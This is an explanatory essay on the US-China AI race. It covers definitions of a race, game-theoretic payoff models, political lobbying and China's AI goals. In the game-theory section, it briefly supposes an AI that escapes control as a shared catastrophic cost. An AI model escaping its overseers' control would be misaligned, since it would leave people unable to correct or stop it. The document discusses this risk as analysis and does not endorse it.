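# The AI race: whether leading in capability or in regulation changes outcomes

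## What makes a competition a race

The "AI race" is the usual name for the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence, especially between the United States and China. Politicians cite it as a reason to build faster and regulate less, and some of their critics reply that there is nothing to win. They disagree partly about facts, such as how soon a follower catches up, and partly about what counts as a race. The definition matters because competitors have reason to act differently if the first to arrive takes nearly everything than if the runner-up also does well.

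A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two AI races, one among roughly five companies and the other between the United States and China. The American companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI mostly publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The European Union matters here mainly as an early regulator. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, governs how organizations collect and use personal data. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for those who build and deploy AI systems according to the risk involved. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner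 and Moon, 2025) calls the act the first comprehensive legal framework for AI.

Experts do not agree on what they mean by a race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gave its contributors no definition, and their papers did not share one. A workable definition has three conditions: the reward depends on the order of arrival, a threshold marks arrival, and going faster requires giving up something else of value, such as money or safety.

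Order matters when coming second pays much less than coming first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and the one who deploys first can expect

L = π(1 − S)V − (1 − π)D − I

Here V is the value of the technology, S the share of the market that goes to the follower, and I the investment. The probability that the system is aligned, roughly that it acts as its makers intend, is π, and D is the damage from the catastrophe that follows if it is not. In a winner-takes-all contest, S is close to zero. If S were one half, the leader and follower would split the market evenly, so the leader would gain no extra share by hurrying. The formula also accounts for the risk of moving fast, since π depends on when the system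 is deployed.

People argue most about the threshold condition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a clearly defined goal state, which is why "there is no GDP race". The only goal state they can find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. With a smaller lead, the losers remain free and may catch up. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line unless one power uses a temporary advantage to conquer or permanently disable the other.

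A competition poses a dilemma only if speed has some drawback, since otherwise everybody would go as fast as possible. Having to spend more money is enough. Speed is usually thought to reduce safety too, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the standard reasons, that a race shortens the time for safety research and draws resources away from it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, concede that safety researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work, in which case slowing capability would slow safety research too. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period before AGI when governments must guess at each other's progress, and argues that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed itself is the danger.

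### Competitions that resemble races

Ordinary market competition rewards being better or cheaper, and only sometimes being earlier. Arbel and Tokson point out that users of AI models care about cost, response time and reliability as well as capability, and that developers change places on the leaderboards from month to month. A company that comes second in such a market still has a business. But competition that doesn't meet the definition of a race can still be dangerous, because a company may feel pressure to hurry and to do less testing or safeguarding than it would choose without rivals.

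In an arms race, each side's position depends on the size of its arsenal relative to the other's. A missile finished in March is worth about as much as one finished in January, unless war breaks out in between, and no number of missiles ends the contest. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how one state's arms development improves its power relative to an adversary, which must then keep pace to maintain its position. An arms race can contain a true race if a new weapon would suddenly overturn the balance. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence, an AI far beyond people at nearly all cognitive tasks, depends on such a sudden jump in military capability. If the rise were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity.

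There is also a contest over adoption, won by whoever puts AI to the best use. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticizes American security circles for preparing for a sprint to AGI when a marathon of diffusion through the economy is more likely. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* adds that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest. The marathon metaphor is slightly misleading because adoption has no finish line.

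### Four test cases

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked on the same principle. According to Arbel and Tokson, o1's existence alone helped imitators, because it showed that the approach worked and thus where to direct their effort. An early launch may win customers and publicity, and it may leave less time for testing. But OpenAI did not cross a threshold that made DeepSeek's product worthless, so this was hurried market competition.

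The 1960s contest to land on the Moon meets all three conditions. Only one country could gain the prestige of landing first, everyone would know when it had happened, and speed cost a great deal of public money. Yet Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) observes that victories in the space race and the nuclear arms race did not last long or mean much. A competition can be a race even if the prize is modest, so showing that AI is a race would not show that winning it justifies any sacrifice.

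When factories adopt AI, the order in which they do it matters little, though being very late can be expensive. A factory gains from using AI well whether or not a factory abroad did so a year earlier. There is also no threshold to cross, since nothing in particular happens when the thousandth factory installs it. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity as an example. Thomas Edison perhaps won that race, and he got rich, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has electricity.

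*The first system able to automate AI research* is the hardest case and the one that matters most. If such a system could build a better successor, which then built a better one, and so on, a lead of a few months might grow until no follower could close it. The order in which developers reached that threshold would then decide nearly everything. Arbel and Tokson reply that the gains would have to compound exponentially, whereas diminishing returns are the norm in technology and the eventual bottlenecks are hardware and electricity. A follower whose own system entered the same cycle would soon catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more open to a runaway lead, because better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns to data and computing power, but they note that a rival could steal the model or sabotage the project. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* raises the possibility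 that AI innovation in general is a continuum with no finish line. Research could likewise be automated task by task, with no clear moment at which anyone won. Whether this case is a race therefore depends on how steeply the returns to automated research rise, which is an empirical question.

### Two payoff tables

Whether two developers or governments in a race will inevitably rush depends on what each gains from rushing. In the standard model from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, each party chooses to be careful or to rush without knowing the other's choice. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, each gets 2. A party that is careful while its rival rushes gets 1. The table gives two possible values for the payoff to a party that rushes alone.

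| A party's choice | Its payoff if the rival is careful | Its payoff if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Rush, when rushing alone pays 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Rush, when rushing alone pays 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

If a party that rushes alone gets 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A party gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful if its rival is careful, and 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful if its rival rushes. Each party does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2, though each would get 3 if both were careful. Both rushing is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name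 comes from a later story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

If the lone rusher gets 2.5, the game is a stag hunt. Care is the best answer to care (3 against 2.5) and rushing is the best answer to rushing (2 against 1), so there are two equilibria. Which one a party should choose depends on the probability p it assigns to the rival being careful. On average, care brings 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and rushing brings 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, so care is the better choice when p is above 2/3. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while each is tempted by a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives a share in the deer a value of 4, a hare 3 and a failed solitary deer hunt 0. With these values, a hunter who thinks his companion equally likely to stay or go will take the hare, so cooperation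 still needs some trust.

The two-thirds figure depends on these payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, who think that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma), put 10 on mutual restraint, 1 on mutual racing, 2 on racing alone and 0 on holding back alone. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice as soon as the chance of a restrained rival exceeds one in nine. A greater fear of losing raises the threshold. If the lone careful party in the table above got −5 instead of 1, because its rival would dominate it, care would be worthwhile only if the chance of a careful rival exceeded about 93 percent. The game would still be a stag hunt, though hardly anybody would risk being careful. It would become a prisoner's dilemma only if a party gained by rushing while its rival was careful, so the prospect of a terrible defeat is not enough to make it one.

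Abraham and colleagues show what determines that gain. In their model, two countries develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to arrive gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, for example from an AI that escapes control. Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, both countries keeping to the baseline is also an equilibrium. If A − B is 8 and x is 0.25, the threshold for c is 2. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

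A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the same idea as a threshold for the probability of catastrophe. If winning is worth W, catastrophe is a loss of D and building nothing counts as zero, then building alone stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe passes W/(W + D). The threshold is 10 percent for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent for someone who thinks the two are equal in size. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe but face different incentives because they weigh the outcomes differently. That difference may not prevent a race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dilemma needs only one party for whom defecting is always the better choice. The other party will foresee this and defect as well.

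Some arguments that racing is a mistake do not yield a stag hunt. After giving less weight to the chance that a winner could dominate the losers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. But on those numbers racing is never worse than restraint and is better whenever the rival races, so restraint is safe only for a party that is certain its rival will also show restraint. Their case therefore has to rest on their further claim that a country can influence what its rival does. A race can also have a structure that neither of the two tables shows. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) illustrates a race with two teenagers driving at a cliff, where the first to swerve loses and both die if neither does. The table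 would match that example if mutual rushing had a payoff of 0 and rushing alone had a payoff of 4, because the best response to a rival that rushes would then be care. Babic and Wong think that AI is closer to a stag hunt.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with the same four payoffs as above (3, 1, 4 and 2) and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. A player who cooperates until the other defects, and then always defects, earns 7.5 in total against a player of the same kind and 4 against a constant defector. A constant defector earns 7 and 5 against the same two opponents. The threshold is again two thirds. Rival chatbot releases are repeated in this way. A race in the strict sense is much less so because, as Abraham and colleagues stress, AGI would arrive only once, leaving no later round in which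 to punish a player who defects.

The choice of table matters because each calls for a different remedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful achieves nothing unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for rushing, and a country that regulates alone gets a payoff of 1. In the stag hunt, the payoffs can stay as they are, but each side needs reason to believe that the other is being careful. Early regulation by one country might then make rivals more careful, if they took it as evidence of restraint. Talk of a race can have the opposite effect, and Arbel and Tokson warn that it may bring about the race it describes. In the table, a small change in belief would be enough. A government that puts the chance of a careful rival at 70 percent does better to be careful, but if a few belligerent speeches lower its estimate to 60 percent, it does better to rush.

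## The argument that the race must be won

American warnings about losing an AI race to China date from 2017. That year China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Transformer's investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the American response, including a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote of a contest at least as important as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, applied the idea to regulation when he told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

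The idea reached official policy through the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In 2021 the commission called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. ChatGPT was released a month later, and according to Transformer, officials then increasingly feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters who spoke to them privately wrote that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Yet the same administration required AI companies to report on safety, so fear of losing did not by itself rule out regulation.

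On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and Donald Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that R1 showed how close the race was and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 was weak evidence for his argument. Its success did not show that the order's reporting requirements had slowed anyone down, and when a follower catches up within months, there is some reason to doubt that hurrying produces a lasting lead.

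In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson quote its opening, which places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The plan made dominance its primary goal, to be achieved in part by removing regulatory barriers.

Officials described the stakes as even higher in 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a Chinese lead the biggest risk on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On September 8 he went further, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and other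 technology leaders agreed. When reporters asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) adds that he thought winning would help deal with the risks.

Republicans and Democrats both argue that America must stay ahead of China in AI. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Cruz was arguing against rules, but Schumer's warning is compatible with strict rules, export controls or a large research budget.

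### The argument in numbered form

In its strongest form, the argument against binding rules has three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a large and lasting advantage over the others.
2. China seeks the same advantage and would use it badly.
3. Binding safety rules would slow American developers enough to lose the lead.

Therefore the United States should avoid such rules or keep them light.

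Amodei has given one of the clearest defenses of the first premise. In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compares powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, all of them Nobel-level experts in every field. He says such a country would speed up science and the economy, and could also control swarms of drones and analyze intelligence. People outside the industry accept the premise too. The Austrian research institute oiip calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China.

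But supporters of the premise do not all mean the same thing by winning. Biden's officials worried about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and Sacks defined winning as a state in which "the world runs on the American technology stack". A contest over whose chips and software the world uses has no threshold, so it is not a race in the strict sense, and the leader can later lose customers. Trump has moved toward the winner-takes-all version. According to the news agency IANS, he said of superintelligence at the end of September 2026 that "you're probably not going to have a second place".

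The second premise concerns China's intentions. Experts disagree about whether China wants the same thing, but American officials often treat the question as settled. Arbel and Tokson report that Vice President JD Vance has suggested that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Bessent told a House committee in mid-September 2026 that it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The argument depends on this premise because a large advantage for a friendly country, such as Britain, would not be a reason to give up safety rules.

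Cruz's remark depends on the third premise, as Zuckerberg's testimony did. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent giving a version of it: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." The premise is more plausible for a pause than for ordinary regulation. A rule that obliges a company to test a finished model for two weeks sets the company back by at most two weeks per model, and perhaps less if it can do other work in the meantime. Whether that would lose the lead depends on how long the lead is.

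Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion depends on comparing the danger of a Chinese lead with the danger of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a testing rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by one. The rule is worth having unless a Chinese lead would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead makes a Chinese lead as grave a danger as possible, but it doesn't show that the danger of a catastrophe is small. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made the comparison when he ordered the use of AI in military systems, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

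A defender of the argument can reply that the two dangers are linked. If Chinese developers took less care than American ones, a Chinese lead would also raise the chance of catastrophe, so winning would be a safety measure. Bessent seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. In the example above, the rule raises the chance of a Chinese lead by one percentage point. Even if such a lead added 50 points to the chance of catastrophe, that rise would add only half a point of risk, and the rule would still be worth having. The reply is much stronger if a rule would almost certainly give China the lead.

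*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) divides the argument differently, into the assumptions that leads last, that safeguards slow developers down, and that speed without safeguards improves national security on balance. Abiri rejects all three. He is criticizing a view he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that every extra month of speed adds more to security than any oversight could. Officials usually make a weaker claim. Trump said that "we can put guardrails" on AI, though he named none, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures as long as the country kept its lead over China. In late September, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord was voluntary, which fits the argument's milder conclusion, and the signatories left open whether its terms might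 later become law.

### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Amodei agrees with much of Trump's argument. In September 2026 he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked governments to require independent evaluators inside every frontier company. He reconciles the two positions by treating the lead as time a country can use to slow down. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that he wants tighter chip controls to lengthen it. On this view, the third premise is true only if the delay is long enough. If American companies lead by six months, for example, a rule that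 delays them by two months still leaves them four months ahead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, also rejects the third premise. It agrees that the more important AI turns out to be, the more important it is for the free world to get it first. But it estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, which gives it a lead of one or two years, and argues that safety rules would change that lead so little that it is unclear whether they would shorten or lengthen it.

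Critics often attack the first two premises of the race argument by denying that a lead is worth much or that China is racing. But a person can accept both premises and still favor binding rules, and someone who doubts that a lead would last might oppose a particular rule only because it is badly written.

### The campaign against state laws

The argument that the race must be won has been most visible in disputes over state laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his stated objection was to its focus on the largest models.

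In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who warned that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements told viewers that China must not get the upper hand. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

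The lobbyist complained about fragmentation. Fifty different sets of rules probably do cost a company more than one set, particularly a small company without many lawyers. But that is an argument for a single federal law, which could be stricter than any state's. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. To justify that, its supporters also had to claim that the rules themselves were too expensive.

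After the Senate vote, the campaign moved toward elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. Its stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements on the same theme.

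### Interested parties

Companies have cited the race when asking for many things besides lighter regulation. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In its comments on Trump's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to the rivalry, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. The defense companies Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking Pentagon contracts, and Scale won one worth $249 million in 2022.

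Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist oversight. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, calls the arms race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the companies' lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats to get policies that suited them.

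An advocate who stands to gain from an argument can still be right. Doctors may be paid to give the vaccines they recommend, which is a reason for patients to look at the evidence but not to conclude that vaccines are useless. Transformer grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

The companies also have conflicting interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, has argued that export controls are a mistake because America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, whose rivals include Chinese developers that need those chips, wants the controls tightened. Each position suits the company that holds it, and they cannot both be the best way to stay ahead. An executive's appeal to the race is therefore poor evidence about which policy would help, even if the race is real.

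Transformer's investigation and the essay in The Wire China are not independent findings, because the investigation draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has funded several of the organizations that shaped Biden's China policy. The advertisements, contracts and public submissions are still a matter of record, but their effect on policy is harder to establish because officials had their own reasons to worry about China.

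### Evidence on whether race language persuades

Researchers have studied the language of the race more than its effects. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, which means it groups ideas that recur in the transcripts. One theme is "AI nationalism". Industry witnesses connected unrestricted development with American values, and several senators then took up the connection. This order suggests that the senators got the idea from the witnesses but does not establish it, because senators question witnesses after hearing their testimony. Some speakers, such as Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, who spoke of an "American way of putting things in place", used national rivalry to argue for a different kind of regulation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the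 academic and policy literature on a closely related framing and finds numerous ways to challenge it. A literature review cannot measure how often politicians use the framing or whom it convinces.

Few experiments test whether race language changes support for regulation. The obvious design would show one group a text about safety rules and another group the same text with a warning about China, then compare their answers. Existing studies come close but don't do this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to rate on a seven-point scale whether AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The study also ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a proposed policy at once to see which ones matter to people, but it varied the features of the regulation, not how the regulation was framed.

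Framing can affect support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a focus on jobs lost to automation raised support among people who knew more about technology. A warning about China might similarly lower support. The high American support for regulation in the seven-country survey suggests that years of race talk have not turned the public against regulation in general. However, the survey question did not mention any drawbacks, and people who favor rules in the abstract may feel differently when told that China will benefit.

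### How talk of a race could start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race narrative as a risk separate from those of an actual race. They saw some basis for the narrative, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. But they worried that the language of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance, and could raise the risk of conflict. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would favor collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

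If one government announces that it intends to dominate AI, its rival cannot tell whether this is a plan or a slogan for voters, so it prepares for the worse possibility by spending more and testing less. The first government then cites those preparations as proof that it was right. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, the international relations term for a situation in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drawing on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds that even without a response from abroad, belief in a race makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely, whether or not the race is real.

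There are signs of the process in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has said that China will never allow any country to achieve AI dominance and that this is why it is so committed to AI leadership. When Amodei called for global coordination and chip controls in the same essay, the state-run *Global Times* dismissed it as a Cold War playbook.

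Some of these statements may be excuses for what the speakers wanted anyway. China announced its goal of AI leadership in 2017, before most of the American rhetoric, so that rhetoric cannot have caused the original ambition. It could still have changed how urgently China pursues the goal, or whether China aims for a particular threshold such as AGI. The effect of the rhetoric is also hard to separate from that of policy, because the chip controls would have given Beijing reason to build its own industry even if American officials had never mentioned a race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on essays from a Cambridge University project that warn of the same self-fulfilling effect in domestic politics, where the race framing narrows the choices politicians consider. That effect may be easier to observe than a change in Chinese strategy,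 since American legislators explain their votes in public.

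## Whether the United States and China want the same thing from AI

The argument that the United States must win the AI race depends on China having the same goal. Testing that means looking separately at China's government, its many competing companies and its army, because different evidence bears on each. A government's aims show in the targets it sets its officials and in how it allocates scarce resources such as advanced chips. A company's aims show partly in what its founders tell investors, and more reliably in how much computing power it devotes to training new models. The useful evidence about the military is its procurement, doctrine and exercises, much of which is secret. A founder's speech about AGI is therefore poor evidence of government policy, and a plan for smarter factories reveals little about the military's aims.

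### The government's targets

China's cabinet, the State Council, launched the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. China can meet these targets without outperforming any other country. The document covers fields ranging from crop breeding and industrial software to elder care and urban planning. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

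In March 2026 China's legislature approved a five-year plan that runs to 2030. The plan extends AI Plus and, in a single clause, commits the government to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The consultancy Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. Its *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* takes the word "exploring" as a sign that Beijing is not yet convinced that ever-larger models are the only route. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, concludes that the focus remains on near-term applications.

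Even the translation is disputed. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would make the clause a promise of versatile software. In a LessWrong discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant points out that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replies that a five-year plan matters more than those documents because promotion criteria usually follow its priorities. If so, it matters whether the clause on general AI sets a target that officials could meet or miss. Unlike AI Plus, it has no percentages or dates.

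Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on April 16, 2026, that the United States and China have different goals for AI. Chinese policymakers, he testified, want a general-purpose technology that will boost many industries and services, rather than AGI (Chan, 2026). He said China is racing to make models more efficient, to get them adopted and to build AI into robots, cars and other machines. Spending figures support his view. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

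Low spending, however, may mean either that a country doesn't want AGI or that it wants AGI but can't buy the chips. Chan thinks that both Beijing's priorities and the shortage of chips and capital have shaped China's choices. How China uses new chips as they become more plentiful would help separate the two explanations. Using them mostly to run factory software and customer service would suggest that AGI was not a priority, while much larger training runs would suggest that China had wanted it but lacked the chips.

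Spending on robots is ambiguous too. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Anyone who shares their view would count a robotics programme as work towards AGI.

Progress on adoption is hard to measure from official figures. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites the state planning agency's figure of more than 80 percent AI penetration in key industries. VietnamPlus' *Ngành AI Trung Quốc vượt 180 tỷ USD* (2026) reports that in the same week an industry ministry official said the share of large manufacturers using AI had passed 30 percent. The two agencies must be counting different things. Still, both chose to report on adoption, which suggests that their superiors ask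 about it.

*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. This desire for control may give them a reason to be wary of a system more capable than its overseers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China, doubt that China's top leaders regard AGI as desirable, and report that most of the country's influential policy advisers do not think it is imminent.

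Beijing still has competitive aims. The five-year plan refers to seizing "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", and Chan told Congress that Chinese firms give their models away partly to win users around the world. Some in Washington define victory as a world running on American technology. They want the same users, so by that definition the two governments have the same goal. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), which also featured Chan, former White House official David Edelman agreed that the race framing is too simple. He added that politicians on both sides use it to advance their aims, but that it is more "baked into the dynamic" in China.

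### Companies, chips and the army

The heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said they want AGI, according to Transformer. Zhipu, however, had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Such statements help companies recruit researchers and attract investors in both China and the United States, so they warrant equal skepticism in both countries.

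The companies' behavior is better evidence, and it suggests that at least some of them want to be at the frontier. When MiniMax released its M4 model in late 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave it 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. He said that his engineers had made M4 55 times as efficient as two months earlier and that a stronger version would follow soon. Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, which reports his remarks, also describes how the delivery company Meituan trained a model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. American data centers deploy hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and the best Chinese models trail American ones by some months. State media have reason to celebrate Chinese progress, but Yan's complaint was hardly propaganda. A company that cared only about selling a cheap, adequate product would also have less reason to rebuild its system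 every few months.

State support for chips is the strongest evidence that Beijing is preparing for something large. Chan calls it a "Manhattan Project-like program", and the government promises "extraordinary measures" toward technological self-reliance in its five-year plan. Nvidia held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips took 41 percent in 2025. Chinese manufacturers hope to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. But the same chips can train a frontier model or run AI shop assistants on a large scale, and a country that has lost access to foreign suppliers would want its own chips for either purpose. The government also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. These point more clearly to frontier AI, because the main reason to put so many chips in one place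 is to train very large models, though a feasibility study comes before a decision to build.

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported accusations of large-scale distillation against Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. The commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) adds that Chinese leaders have not pressed companies about their training methods the way they have about using domestic chips. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete with the accused firms. The commission has a position of its own too, since it recommended in 2024 that the United States start a Manhattan Project for AGI, according to *Superintelligence and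 the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

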